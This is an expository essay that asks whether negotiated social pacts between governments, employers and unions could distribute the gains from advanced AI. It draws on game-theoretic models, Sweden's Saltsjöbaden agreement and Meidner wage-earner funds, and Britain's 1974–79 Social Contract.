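# Could Corporatist Social Pacts Govern the Distribution of Gains from Advanced AI?

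## What a social pact is and why either side keeps it

A social pact is a negotiated agreement between a government, employers and trade unions that covers wages, social policy or economic reform for a whole country. The unions usually promise wage restraint, accepting smaller pay rises than they could win by striking. Employers promise investment or jobs, and the government adds things only it can supply, such as tax cuts or better pensions. Most pacts have been European, though Australia, South Korea and South Africa have had them too. Colombo, Tirelli and Visser (2010), in *Reinterpreting social pacts*, found that pacts were about as frequent at the start of the twenty-first century as in the 1970s, even though unions had lost political influence.

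Social pacts have come up again in arguments about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work, or enough of it to change how much employers depend on people. Such AI could make a country much richer while most of the gain went to the owners of capital. A pact is one way to share the gain, and in 2026 Spain's government is seeking a national pact on AI. Whether such a pact could work depends a good deal on why each side kept earlier ones, a question political scientists and economists were studying long before the debate about AI.

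### Who signs and what they trade

Unions and employers usually negotiate through peak associations, the national bodies that speak for many unions or many employers. Colombo and colleagues describe a pact as a publicly announced policy contract that sets out the issues and targets, the means of reaching them, and the tasks of each signatory. Under their definition, employers sign only in some cases, and their analysis treats employers as secondary to a bargain between government and unions. That is reasonable when the bargain is over pension or labour law reform, but less so when it is over the gains from investment, because employers decide what happens to profits.

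Unions accept lower pay and give up strikes that might have won them more. In return they may get jobs, lower inflation or a social wage, meaning benefits such as health care, pensions and tax cuts that a government grants in exchange for wage restraint. Employers get predictable labour costs and fewer stoppages. The government gets lower inflation, or a reform it would have struggled to pass alone. In exchange, it bears the cost to the budget and gives unions and employers a say in policy-making.

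The terms of social pacts have changed over time. In the 1970s and early 1980s, left-wing governments made pacts with friendly unions, which accepted wage moderation in return for more welfare spending or lower inflation. Right-wing governments signed some of the later pacts, and many of those reduced public spending and weakened job protection. Hancké and Rhodes (2005), in *EMU and Labor Market Institutions in Europe*, describe the pacts of the 1990s as broad deals that covered wages as well as social and employment policy.

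A union may sign a pact that cuts spending to avoid something worse. Hassel (2003) argues that governments in this period could threaten unions with tight monetary policy, which raises unemployment, so unions could either negotiate the adjustment or suffer it. This contradicts the older view that governments bought restraint from unions. On both accounts, though, a union compares the pact with its fallback, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement or if the agreement ends. A government can make a pact attractive by improving its terms or by making the fallback worse.

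An ordinary wage agreement is between a union and one or more employers, and it settles pay and conditions for the workers it covers. It can cover a great many people and still not be a social pact, because neither side can change a tax rate. Siegel (2005), in *Social pacts revisited*, notes that people also use "social pact" for deals in one industry, region or company. A company deal may be very generous to the company's workers, but it is a sectional bargain, one that benefits the workers of a single firm or trade and leaves others out. A country could have many of these without sharing much with the wider population.

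Unlike a statute, which binds even people who never agreed to it, a pact rests on the consent of its signatories. Any part of it that needs new law still has to go through parliament. Colombo and colleagues argue that this is partly why governments want pacts, since voters tend to approve of a public agreement and their approval helps the government win parliament's support. A government can always legislate without the unions or do nothing, and it makes concessions when a fight with the unions would hurt it more than conceding would.

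Some pacts are much deeper than others. Avdagic, Rhodes and Visser's *The Emergence and Evolution of Social Pacts* distinguishes "shadow" pacts, "headline" pacts, coordinated wage setting, and embedded pacts, which come close to a permanent system of joint policy-making.

### Corporatism, imposed and voluntary

Such a permanent system, in which a few large organisations of labour and capital share in making public policy, is called corporatism. Fascist governments used the word for their own arrangements, but the political scientist Philippe Schmitter tried to make it a neutral analytical term. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter 1974) defines corporatism as a system in which a limited number of bodies represent people according to their function in the economy. Each body is the only one in its category and has an internal hierarchy. Membership is compulsory, and the bodies do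 not compete. The state recognises, licenses or even creates them, and grants each a monopoly on speaking for its category. In exchange, the bodies accept some control over how they choose leaders and what they demand.

This is an ideal type, and Schmitter did not expect any country to match it completely. He contrasted it with pluralism, in which any number of voluntary groups compete for members and influence without a license from the state.

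The definition covered both democratic Sweden and Portugal, then a dictatorship, and Schmitter expected readers to object. He answered that the definition lists features of a system without specifying how they came about. There may be only one union confederation because its rivals merged or lost out, or because the state abolished them. Workers may have to join because they need the union's services, or because a decree requires it. Union leaders may limit their demands because they agreed to a procedure, or because the police enforce the limits.

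Schmitter calls a system societal corporatism when the first explanation applies in each case, and his best examples are Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark. He calls it state corporatism when the second applies, and lists Fascist Italy, Vichy France, Austria under Dollfuss, Portugal, Spain and several Latin American countries, along with Nazi Germany, which he considers an ambiguous case. *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) similarly distinguishes dictatorships, which used corporate bodies to pass down the will of a ruling party, from the postwar democracies, where groups organised more freely and took part in government on condition that they accepted the primacy of parliament.

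If a government can jail strikers, their restraint is not a concession, and nobody has to offer them anything in return. Social pacts belong to the voluntary kind of corporatism, where either side can walk out, so we need to explain why both stay. Schmitter suggested a historical explanation, which he called speculative, that concentrated ownership, international competition and the growing role of the state made it necessary to draw workers into the political process in advanced capitalist countries. This explains why a ruling class might want a settlement, but does little to explain why a strong union would accept one.

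### Why a large organisation might ask for less

The economist Mancur Olson complained that writers on corporatism had plenty of facts but no theory with a logical structure. He had supplied one in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) and restated it in a reply to critics, *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* (1986).

Take a group whose members receive a share q of national income. Suppose that the group wins an amount G for its members, through a favourable law or a monopoly wage, and that the resulting inefficiency costs the country L. The members bear only their own share of that cost, qL, so the group comes out ahead as long as

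G > qL, or equivalently L < G/q.

A group with 1% of national income therefore gains from the struggle until the country loses 100 for every 1 the group wins, while a group with half of national income stops gaining when the country loses 2 for every 1. The same arithmetic applies when a group spends its own resources on making the country richer. It bears the whole cost but receives only its share of the benefit, so the small group needs a return of 100 to 1 to break even and the large group needs only 2 to 1.

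Olson calls the large group an encompassing organisation because its members make up such a large part of society that they bear much of the damage from its demands. It need not be more public-spirited than the small group. Olson concedes that it will still take from the other half of society when the damage is modest.

Olson explicitly measures size by income-earning capacity, not by the number of members. A union confederation could therefore keep every member and still become less encompassing if the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) fell. His argument also applies to whoever makes the decision. A confederation may see the sense in restraint while each of its member unions, taken alone, is in the position of the 1% group and would like an exception for itself. A peak association therefore gains little from being large if it cannot hold its members to a deal.

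Even a disciplined and encompassing union has another reason to worry about wage restraint, which raises profits but gives the union no say in what the owners do with them.

### Profit, investment and restraint

*The Structure of Class Conflict in Democratic Capitalist Societies* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1982) models when workers would tolerate private profit at all. In the compromise it describes, workers consent to profit, and capitalists consent to democratic institutions through which workers can press claims for material gains. The state coordinates and enforces the terms. Przeworski later explained the model more simply in a chapter for Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986).

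Under capitalism, most investment comes out of profits, so workers who took all of this year's profit would have a smaller economy to draw on later. But owners can also consume profits, hoard them or send them abroad instead of investing them. Even if they do invest, the market doesn't oblige them to share the proceeds. Workers therefore have a reason to leave profits alone only if they can be fairly sure that those profits will raise their wages later.

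Let P be profits and W wages in a given year, s the fraction of profits that owners invest, and c the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output. Assume that workers save nothing. Next year's output is then

Y(t+1) = (1 + s/c) P(t) + W(t).

A pact adds a rule for wages, which in its simplest form is

W(t+1) − W(t) = r P(t).

Here r is the fraction of this year's profits that turns into a wage rise. Przeworski treats it as a measure of union militancy. A compromise requires r to be above zero and below 1 + s/c, the level at which wages would consume the profits and everything earned by reinvesting them.

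Suppose profits are 100, wages are 200, c is 2.5 and r is 0.1. If owners invest half of their profits, output rises from 300 to 320. Wages rise to 210 and profits to 110, so both sides gain. If owners instead consume all of their profits, output stays at 300. The same rule still raises wages to 210, so profits fall to 90.

Workers choose r to get the highest wages over time, allowing for how owners will respond, and owners choose s to maximise their own future consumption. The outcome depends heavily on how sure workers are that the bargain will hold. If they are unsure and not very militant to begin with, they do best to claim about a tenth of current profits, while if they are unsure and already militant, they do better to go on to claim everything, including the firms. If they are reasonably sure, the best result they can get under capitalism is low militancy combined with high investment.

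Both sides therefore benefit from institutions that make promises more certain. In Przeworski's account, corporatism serves this purpose by committing the parties beyond a single wage round or term of government. He points to Sweden, where a Supreme Court decision made collective agreements binding in 1916, and where by 1926 the parties could sue each other in labour courts for unfair bargaining.

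The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Working Class Power, Capitalist Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes "negative" from "positive" compromises. In a negative compromise, neither side can win outright, so they settle somewhere between victory and defeat. In a positive one, both do better by cooperating than by fighting. Przeworski and Wallerstein show that a positive compromise is possible. The pacts Hassel describes look closer to the negative kind, at least from the union's side.

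The model treats workers as one actor and owners as another, which is a strong simplification. It also assumes that more investment means more output to divide, and it leaves out investment that lets owners operate with fewer workers.

### The commitment problem as a repeated game

In all of these bargains, the two sides deliver their parts at different times. A union that holds back on pay this year cannot get the money back if the employer moves the profits abroad next year. The employer also takes a risk, because the union can demand more once the employer has built a factory that it cannot easily move. A government can promise a pension increase that its successor repeals. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the party making it will later gain by breaking it.

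Przeworski and Wallerstein rely on the state to enforce the pact. But Przeworski also argues that every government in a capitalist economy, whichever party is in office, depends on private investment for its revenue and its chances of re-election. A government may therefore hesitate to punish employers who can respond by investing less. A pact is much more likely to last if each side would rather keep it than break it, even without an enforcer.

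A small repeated game shows when this is so. An employer earns 40 a year as long as it keeps the pact. In any year it can break the pact and earn 55, because it still benefits from the union's restraint without keeping its own side of the bargain. From the next year on, the union stops cooperating, and the employer earns 30 a year amid strikes and higher pay claims.

The employer also cares somewhat less about later years than about this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit of income next year is worth 0.9 today, a unit the year after is worth 0.81, and so on. The value of keeping the pact for good is

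40 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.81 × 40 + … = 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400.

The value of breaking it now is one good year followed by conflict:

55 + 0.9 × 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 55 + 270 = 325.

Since 400 is more than 325, the employer keeps its word, and the pact holds without goodwill or a court.

In general, write A for yearly income under the agreement, B for income in the year of the breach, F for the yearly fallback and δ for the discount factor. The employer keeps the pact if

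A / (1 − δ) ≥ B + δF / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

B − A ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (A − F).

The employer will keep the pact only if its one-time gain from cheating is no more than the present value of what it loses in every later year. With the numbers above, the gain is 15 and the loss is 90. Leverage is the loss that one side can impose on the other by withholding what it controls. The union's leverage is the yearly difference between A and F, which is 10 here.

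The condition also depends on the employer's patience. If the discount factor is 0.5, keeping the pact is worth 80 and breaking it is worth 85, so the same employer with the same union now cheats. It does so whenever its discount factor is below 0.6. That can happen for ordinary reasons, such as expecting to sell the business soon or doubting that the pact will survive the next election.

Patience helps keep a signed pact alive, but it can also delay the signing. Colombo and colleagues built a different repeated game, about whether a government and a union reach a pact in the first place. The government does not know whether the union is truly tough or a moderate one that is bluffing. It can find out by refusing the union's terms, but doing so brings a damaging dispute. A patient government is more willing to accept that dispute because it puts more weight on the benefit of a union that gives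 in later. The study's data fit this, with pacts less likely where a government could expect longer in office.

The employer's game assumes that the union notices a breach at once, which is optimistic when the promise was to invest, and that it will carry on the conflict indefinitely, although strikes hurt its own members. A condition of the same form, with different numbers, must also hold for the union. A large pay rise this year may tempt it more than steady growth, particularly when jobs are plentiful and striking puts little at risk. Even if both conditions hold, the pact is only one possible outcome, because if each side expects the other to cheat, neither has a reason to start cooperating.

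In the game, whether the pact holds depends heavily on F. With everything else unchanged, the employer's fallback could improve because it can move production abroad or, with advanced AI, because it needs fewer workers. At a fallback of 38 a year, breaking the pact is worth 397 and the employer still keeps it. At 39, breaking is worth 406 and the pact fails, although the employer was earning more each year inside it than it will earn outside. The union has done nothing wrong, and the terms have not changed. The question for the historical cases is what the parties to real pacts did when one side's fallback improved.

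## Sweden, 1938 to 1992: a long bargain that broke over ownership

Until the early 1930s, Sweden lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its workforce, than any other country, according to *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi, 2006). In December 1938, the country's two main peak associations, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) and the Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF), signed a Basic Agreement at Saltsjöbaden, a resort outside Stockholm. After the Second World War, Sweden became famous for industrial peace. The bargain that grew out of the agreement lasted about half a century, and employers ended it when most Swedish workers still belonged to a union.

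### What the two sides signed in 1938

The Social Democrats formed a government in 1932 with support from the Agrarian Party. They later proposed a law to regulate industrial conflict, but parliament rejected the bill in 1935. Neither LO nor SAF wanted the state to write the rules, so they negotiated their own agreement and took much of its section on strikes and lockouts from the rejected bill.

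The agreement set procedures that both sides had to follow before a strike or lockout. It protected neutral third parties and included rules for disputes that threatened vital public services. Employers now had to give notice and consult before dismissing anyone with more than a year's service. They also stopped using strikebreakers, although they never formally promised to.

The agreement set no wages and left owners in charge of their firms. *Partsrelationer och makt* (Kjellberg 2016) describes a compromise in which unions sought a fairer division of what firms produced while the owners of capital kept their power over production.

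Saltsjöbaden was one part of a larger exchange that Korpi calls the "Historical Compromise". It was not a social pact by itself, because the government did not sign it. In the larger exchange, Social Democratic governments pursued full employment, which Korpi thinks was probably the most important gain for workers. The governments also gave the most efficient companies good conditions for investing and expanding.

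### Why employers signed

Korpi attributes the compromise to labour's growing power. After 1932, employers faced a Social Democratic government that looked likely to stay, and they could no longer expect to win by fighting, so their fallback in the repeated game was worse. Korpi also warns against taking the employers' signature as proof that they wanted the compromise. He sees them as "consenters", who accept a version of a social reform once their better options have gone, rather than "protagonists", who put it on the agenda.

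The political scientist Peter Swenson argues that many employers had their own reasons to want the deal. Exporters could not raise prices to cover higher wages, but building firms could because they faced no foreign competition. Construction workers therefore struck often and earned more, which annoyed both employers and unions in the export industries. In his account, these employers and unions formed an alliance against the building unions and brought about the 1938 limits on strikes. SAF had also used large lockouts to push LO to control its member unions more tightly. SAF's members stood to earn more under the agreement, whatever their fallback was.

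Korpi objects that exporters and domestic producers quarrelled in most Western countries, but industrial conflict fell from very high to very low levels only in Sweden, Norway and Austria, the only three where Social Democrats established themselves in government for decades after the war. He adds that from 1933 to 1953 the heads of Sweden's five largest multinationals ran a private "Directors' Club" that tried to bring the Social Democrats down. Its members included Sigfrid Edström, the SAF chairman, whom Swenson had presented as a builder of consensus between the classes. This is good evidence that the big exporters opposed the government, but Edström could have wanted a different government and still found an agreement with LO useful.

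The minutes of LO's wage policy meetings provide a more direct test. For *The Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model*, Bengtsson read about 1,500 pages of them, covering 1939 to 1959. The meetings were secret and the minutes verbatim, so any understanding with the exporters ought to appear in them. Bengtsson found no sign that export industry led on wages in the years after Saltsjöbaden. In 1938 only 37% of LO's members worked under a national agreement, and each union took what it could get. The distinction between export and domestic industries first came up in 1948, in a discussion of future wage policy. A coordinated policy came only in the 1950s, and Bengtsson attributes it mainly to a belief within LO that the labour movement had to take responsibility for the whole economy. That is close to what Olson would expect of an encompassing organisation.

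The minutes record only the union side, so they cannot establish what employers wanted. Still, they are strong evidence against the view that Swedish wage restraint began with an export alliance, and Korpi's account of the signing looks stronger than Swenson's. Swenson is more convincing about SAF itself, which was a strong organisation and helped make LO a partner that could keep its promises. The disagreement matters for explaining what came later. If employers stayed because labour was powerful, they should have left when it weakened, but if they stayed because the arrangement was useful to them, they could leave once it stopped being useful, regardless of how many members the unions had.

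### Equal pay and the end of weak firms

Full employment was a problem for LO because when workers are scarce, each union can push up pay, causing inflation that leaves nobody much better off. In the early 1950s two of LO's economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, proposed a way to keep unemployment low without inflation and to combine growth with small differences in pay. *The Swedish Model* (Turner, 1986) describes the proposal as an attempt to reconcile the unions' demand for equity with the economy's need for efficiency.

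Suppose that, for the same kind of work, a textile mill could afford a wage of 80, a paper mill 100 and a carmaker 120. If each firm bargained separately, wages would be near those figures. Under the Rehn-Meidner model, a central agreement sets a wage of 100 for all three, because unions demand equal pay for equal work, however profitable the employer. The textile mill must then become more efficient or close. The carmaker pays 20 less per worker than it could, which leaves it with money to expand.

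In this arrangement, the state keeps taxes high enough to hold down demand and squeeze profits generally, so that firms cannot easily raise both wages and prices. It also runs an active labour market policy, which includes retraining, vocational education, help with moving to another region, and matching people to vacancies (Erixon 2013). When the textile mill closes, its workers learn a new trade and go to the carmaker, at a wage no lower than they would have earned in any other firm.

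This is why Swedish unions could accept automation. A union that organises only the textile mill has every reason to fight a machine that replaces its members. LO organised the carmaker's workers too, and a displaced member could expect another job at the standard rate. In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) wrote that few union movements were as positive about investment and new technology, and credited this mostly to a successful employment policy. The argument depends on the expanding firms hiring, because retraining the textile workers would do little for them if the carmaker could grow without taking on more people.

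SAF did not object, since a common wage stopped its members from bidding against each other for labour. The system never worked as neatly as in the example, because profitable firms that were short of workers paid more than the central agreement required. This wage drift gave the carmaker's workers some of its extra profit and made pay less equal. But the carmaker kept much of the profit, and by the late 1960s LO's members had begun to ask who was benefiting from their wage restraint.

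### Shares in return for restraint

Meidner pointed out that when workers in a successful company held back their wage demands, the money stayed in the company as profit for the shareholders rather than going to low-paid workers elsewhere. The union could have claimed it as wages, but that would have meant giving up equal pay. Workers therefore left profits unclaimed without any say in how they were used, a position that Przeworski and Wallerstein modelled a few years later.

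LO's 1971 congress asked for a study of the problem, which Meidner led with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond. Their plan came out in August 1975. LO asked 18,000 members about it, and the LO congress adopted it in June 1976. Meidner gave the plan three aims: to support the policy of equal pay, to counteract the concentration of wealth, and to increase employees' influence over the economy.

Under the design described in *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), a company would issue new voting shares each year worth 20% of its pre-tax profits and give them to wage-earner funds under union control. No cash would leave the firm. The funds could never sell the shares, and individual workers would own no part of them. Dividends would go to common purposes such as education and research. Meidner proposed to exempt firms with fewer than 50 or 100 employees. This would have excluded about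 98% of firms, but the plan would still have covered 60 to 70% of employees. The congress wanted the threshold as low as possible.

The effect on ownership is a matter of compound dilution. Take a firm with 100 shares, each worth 1, that makes a profit of 10. It issues 2 new shares to the funds, which then own 2 out of 102. The old shareholders' part has shrunk by a factor of 1/1.02. If the firm earns the same rate every year and nobody else buys or sells, their part shrinks by the same factor each time. After n years the funds hold

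1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2p)^n,

where p is profit as a fraction of equity. With profits of 10%, this gives the funds 18% after ten years and 33% after twenty, and a majority after about 35. With profits of 20%, they gain 4% a year in new shares and reach a majority in the eighteenth year. LO published its own table in 1976, which Ikebe reproduces, and its figures are slightly lower.

| Years | Profits of 10%: formula | Profits of 10%: LO | Profits of 20%: formula | Profits of 20%: LO |
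|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 32% | 30% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% | 54% | 52% |
| 35 | 50% | 49% | 75% | 72% |

The funds would thus take over the most profitable companies first, which were the ones that had gained most from wage restraint. The old owners would lose control over time, but they would not necessarily become poorer. If a firm with equity of 100 kept its whole profit of 10, its equity would be 110 at the end of the year, and about 108 of that would still belong to them.

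On paper, the plan dealt with the unions' side of the commitment problem. Workers would receive their return in the same year they held back on pay, as a vested claim, meaning a right to income or ownership that lasts even if the agreement that created it ends. LO could have abandoned wage restraint the next year without losing any shares.

The plan made the problem worse for employers. Owners keep a pact to secure future income and control, and Meidner had given a rough date for the end of that control. He told a union magazine in 1975, "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power" (quoted in Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Saltsjöbaden had lasted partly because it left the question of who controlled firms out of the bargaining. Two laws of the mid-1970s, on job protection and on the unions' right to take part in management decisions, had already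 begun to reopen that question.

### The law of 1983

The Social Democratic leadership never liked the plan. Olof Palme, the party leader, was reluctant to fight an election on it, and the party lost office in September 1976, three months after LO's congress. A joint proposal from LO and the party in 1978 kept the compulsory share issues but exempted firms with fewer than 500 employees. In 1981 a group under Kjell-Olof Feldt, who became finance minister the following year, dropped the share issues and proposed that the funds receive cash and buy shares on the stock market. The leadership now presented the funds chiefly as a way to supply Swedish industry with capital.

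SAF began campaigning against the funds in 1978 and stepped up the campaign after the Social Democrats returned to power in 1982. It had founded a publishing house, Timbro, modelled on a British free-market think tank, and it adopted rallies and slogans from the labour movement. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57%, and support fell from 27% to 15%. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Yet voters ranked the funds only sixth among issues in the 1982 election and sixteenth in 1985, and the Social Democrats won both elections.

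Westerberg believes that the employers' refusal to compromise made the party repeatedly soften its proposal. Ikebe disagrees, pointing out that most of the campaigning came after the party had removed the part of the plan that threatened private ownership. The dates support Ikebe's point, since Feldt's proposal appeared in February 1981 and the most intense campaigning ran from then until 1983. But politicians can give way to a campaign they expect, and Feldt regarded Meidner's plan as a liability in national elections. The late limits on how much the funds could own are easier to attribute to the employers.

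Parliament passed the law in December 1983. It set up five regional funds within the public pension system, with union representatives in seven of the nine seats on each board. Their money came from a payroll charge of 0.2% and a 20% tax on profits above a threshold. Each fund received 400 million kronor a year, but only until 1990, and none could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. A fund could pass half its votes in a company to the local union. That gave the union little influence, and the funds never pooled their holdings to take control of a company. When one fund asked for a seat on the board of the clothing company H&M, the main owner refused.

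At the end of 1991 the wage-earner funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor. Their listed shares made up 2.6% of the Stockholm exchange's value, which made the funds the eighth-largest owner of shares there. Barenberg gives a figure of 7% in a recent call to revive Meidner's idea through American pension funds. Westerberg takes the lower figure from a 1992 book on the owners of Sweden's listed companies, and warns that some official calculations also count two separate public pension funds.

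A centre-right government under Carl Bildt took office in October 1991, and its first bill abolished the funds. It scattered the assets so that no later government could bring the funds back. About 6.5 billion kronor went to two new venture capital companies, and the firms that had paid the most in profit tax became major shareholders in them. Around 20 billion, including gains from a rising stock market, went to research foundations and universities. Bure, one of the venture capital companies, later became a large investor in private hospitals and schools.

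The funds lasted only as long as the parliamentary majority that supported them, although their shares had looked like a vested claim. Nobody had a personal stake to defend. Meidner had ruled out individual holdings because workers who could sell their shares would dilute the funds' power, which was a sound reason at the time. But Ikebe notes that the funds were politically vulnerable because individuals saw no benefit from them, and in 1981 the president of the metalworkers' union was already demanding a direct financial benefit for each worker. If several million Swedes had received a yearly dividend, the government would probably have lost more votes by abolishing the funds.

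### Why employers left

Meanwhile, the wage bargaining system was breaking down. In 1983 the engineering employers left the central negotiations and made their own agreement with the metalworkers. SAF gave up its role in wage negotiations altogether in 1990 (Lundqvist 2005, *The Employers in the Swedish Model*). In 1991 it decided to withdraw from the boards of state agencies, where it had sat alongside the unions for decades.

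The wage-earner funds may have helped break the bargain. Westerberg argues that business owners saw them as a threat to their existence, and in a 1983 poll 72% of entrepreneurs called them the biggest threat they faced. The campaign against the funds changed SAF from an organisation that negotiated with the unions and advised the state into one that argued for lower taxes and a smaller public sector. SAF then saw less reason to sit on public boards with LO.

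The timing fits less well for wage bargaining. By 1988 only 14% of entrepreneurs still called the funds the biggest threat, and the funds' financing was due to stop in 1990. The historian Ilja Viktorov, whose account Westerberg reports, thinks that SAF's members were already quarrelling over collective bargaining before the campaign, and that SAF used the issue of the funds to unite them.

There were many other reasons for it. Nominal wages rose by 40% between 1974 and 1976, just as foreign competition was hitting steel, shipbuilding and textiles. Employers had valued central agreements largely because they made labour costs predictable, and with wage drift they no longer did. *Labor Markets, Production Strategies, and Wage Bargaining Institutions* (Pontusson and Swenson, 1996) emphasises changes in how engineering firms produced. These firms wanted to use pay to attract and motivate skilled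 workers, but central agreements kept narrowing pay differences. From the mid-1980s, companies could also raise money abroad much more easily, and the large multinationals had less need of a settlement at home.

Danish unions and politicians discussed similar funds but never introduced them, and centralised bargaining broke down there as well. *Power, Flexibility, and the Breakdown of Centralized Wage Bargaining* (Iversen 1996) attributes both breakdowns to an alliance between employers who wanted flexible pay and better-paid workers who had tired of wage levelling. Sweden's central bargaining would therefore probably have ended even without the Meidner funds. The funds made SAF's departure hostile and extended it from wage talks to joint policy-making.

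SAF's withdrawal from bargaining in 1990 also bears on the older argument about 1938. That year, the Social Democrats were in office, about four in five employees belonged to a union, and unemployment was below 2%. If employers had stayed in the bargain only because the unions and their party were strong, they should not have left in 1990. Swenson's view that employers keep an arrangement for as long as it serves them explains the exit better than the signing. Korpi could reply that he measures labour's power relative to capital's, and that capital had become stronger because it could move. Either way, the employers' alternative to the bargain improved without the unions losing members, and LO had no way to make employers stay.

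### The agreements of 1997 and 2022

Bargaining survived, and in 1997 unions and employers in manufacturing signed the Industry Agreement, which set a timetable for wage talks and allowed independent mediators to step in before the old contracts ran out. The pay rise agreed in manufacturing has since been the norm for the rest of the economy. This gave export industry the leading role that Bengtsson could not find in LO's minutes from the 1940s. The agreement restrains wages, but it has no counterpart to the funds and gives workers no claim on the resulting profits.

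The Basic Agreement of 1938 also remains in force, with changes. An attempt to replace it ended in deadlock in 2009 (Eurofound 2009). In 2022 the parties reached a new agreement on job security and retraining, which came closer to a true social pact because the state changed the law and paid for part of it. Employers gained more freedom over dismissals, including the right to exempt three people from the rule that the last hired must be the first to go. In return, employees who have worked long enough can study for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay, up to a ceiling, and people on fixed-term contracts get permanent jobs sooner. Like Rehn and Meidner's model, the agreement makes restructuring easier for firms and helps the workers who have to move, and it too leaves ownership unchanged.

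## Britain and Australia: the same exchange, four years and thirteen

Britain and Australia each had a pact between a labour party and its allied unions, with employers mostly playing a minor role. Both governments took office during high inflation and offered social policy in return for wage restraint. Britain's Social Contract began in 1974 and collapsed in the strikes of 1978–79. Australia's Prices and Incomes Accord began in 1983 and ended when the Labor Party lost office in 1996. The Accord borrowed from the Social Contract. Ralph Willis, who introduced the Accord as Australia's employment minister, had visited Britain in the late 1970s to study the earlier pact. He thought it had gone fairly well until the government insisted on an unrealistic pay limit.

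### Britain: from advice to a £6 limit

In 1973, while in opposition, the Labour Party outlined a bargain with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions. Labour would repeal the Industrial Relations Act of 1971, a Conservative law that put unions under a special court. It would also hold down rents and food prices and spend more on social programmes. In return, the unions would moderate their pay claims. Labour returned to office in March 1974, repealed the act within months and froze council rents for a year.

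The unions' promise was vague. The TUC's pay guidelines, which appear in Hansard (1975), the official record of parliament, were recommendations to each union's negotiators. They advised waiting twelve months between major pay rises and claiming enough to cover all price rises since the last settlement, so that real incomes stayed level. A negotiator could follow this advice exactly and still keep inflation going, because each settlement added the past year's price rises to employers' wage costs. By mid-1975, retail prices had risen at an annual rate of nearly 38% over six months, and pay settlements of well over 30% were becoming normal, according to a government speech in Hansard (1976).

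On 11 July 1975 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, announced that for a year from August nobody could receive a rise of more than £6 a week, and people who earned over £8,500 a year could receive nothing. The flat limit favoured the low-paid. Someone on £30 a week, the TUC's target for a minimum wage, could gain up to 20%, while someone on £100 could gain only 6%. The TUC's General Council had accepted the limit by 19 votes to 13. In return, the government extended price controls and spent £70 million to continue food subsidies and another £80 million to slow the rise in council rents.

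Wilson ruled out criminal penalties for workers, and the sanctions he listed all fell on employers (Hansard 1975). A firm that broke the limit could not use any part of the pay rise to justify higher prices. It also lost its chance of discretionary government aid, and the government would consider its record when awarding contracts. Ministers held in reserve a draft law that would make it illegal for an employer to exceed the limit.

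The limit quickly slowed pay growth. Average earnings had risen by about 30% in the year to mid-1975. According to the TUC Library's *The origins of the ‘Winter of Discontent’, 1978-9*, they rose by 14% under the £6 limit and by 8% under its successor, which allowed rises of between £2.50 and £4 a week. To help secure the second limit, the chancellor offered tax reliefs that depended on union agreement.

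Inflation slowed less than pay growth, so real wages fell. International Socialism, a magazine hostile to the pact, reported in 1977 that earnings had risen by 20.2% in two years and prices by 25.7%. It subtracted one figure from the other to get a real fall of 5.5%. The correct calculation, dividing 1.202 by 1.257, gives a fall of about 4.4%, which is still a large loss over two years.

Workers had made up the loss by the spring of 1978. Official figures in Hansard (1978) show that the average manual worker's income, after tax and inflation and including child benefits, grew by 0.4% a year between March 1974 and May 1978, compared with 2.0% a year over the previous four years. The pact therefore left the average manual worker only slightly better off than at the start, despite three years of restraint.

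The government was also cutting back its own side of the exchange. Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund in 1976, and History Revealed's *What was the Winter of Discontent?* says that the terms of the loan ended the commitment to better social welfare and that the unions felt betrayed. In July 1977, Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, asked negotiators to keep increases in earnings within 10% (Hansard, 1977). The TUC still went along with another year of moderation, on the understanding that free bargaining would then return.

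### The Ford settlement and the winter strikes

In July 1978 the government announced a new pay norm of 5%, when inflation was about 8%. The TUC rejected it within a week. Most union leaders still wanted Labour to win the next election and urged Callaghan to hold one that autumn, warning that they could not guarantee to keep their members at work through the winter. He decided to wait. The Social Contract was hardly a pact from this point, since the government had set the terms alone.

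The first big test came at Ford. The company had had a good year and could afford to pay more, but its managers offered 5% because it also sold to the government. About 15,000 workers walked out on 22 September without their union's approval. The union made the strike official two weeks later, and 57,000 people eventually took part. In November Ford settled for 17% and accepted that it would face sanctions.

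The government imposed the sanctions on Ford and 220 other companies. On 13 December the House of Commons voted against them, and Callaghan, who no longer had a majority, dropped them. Since the policy had never included penalties for workers, the government now had no way to enforce the norm in private industry.

Lorry drivers began an unofficial strike in early January 1979, and their union endorsed it about a week later. The drivers won pay rises of up to 20%. Refuse collectors, hospital staff and, in parts of the north-west, gravediggers also stopped work. The Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher won the election in May and passed laws that restricted picketing.

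The table combines inflation figures from Hansard (1985) with strike figures from Hansard's *Industrial disputes* (1979).

| Year | Retail price inflation | Working days lost to disputes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 9.2% | 7.2 |
| 1974 | 16.1% | 14.7 |
| 1975 | 24.2% | 6.0 |
| 1976 | 16.6% | 3.3 |
| 1977 | 15.8% | 10.1 |
| 1978 | 8.3% | 9.4 |
| 1979 | 13.4% | 6.5 (January to April), 20.7 (May to October) |

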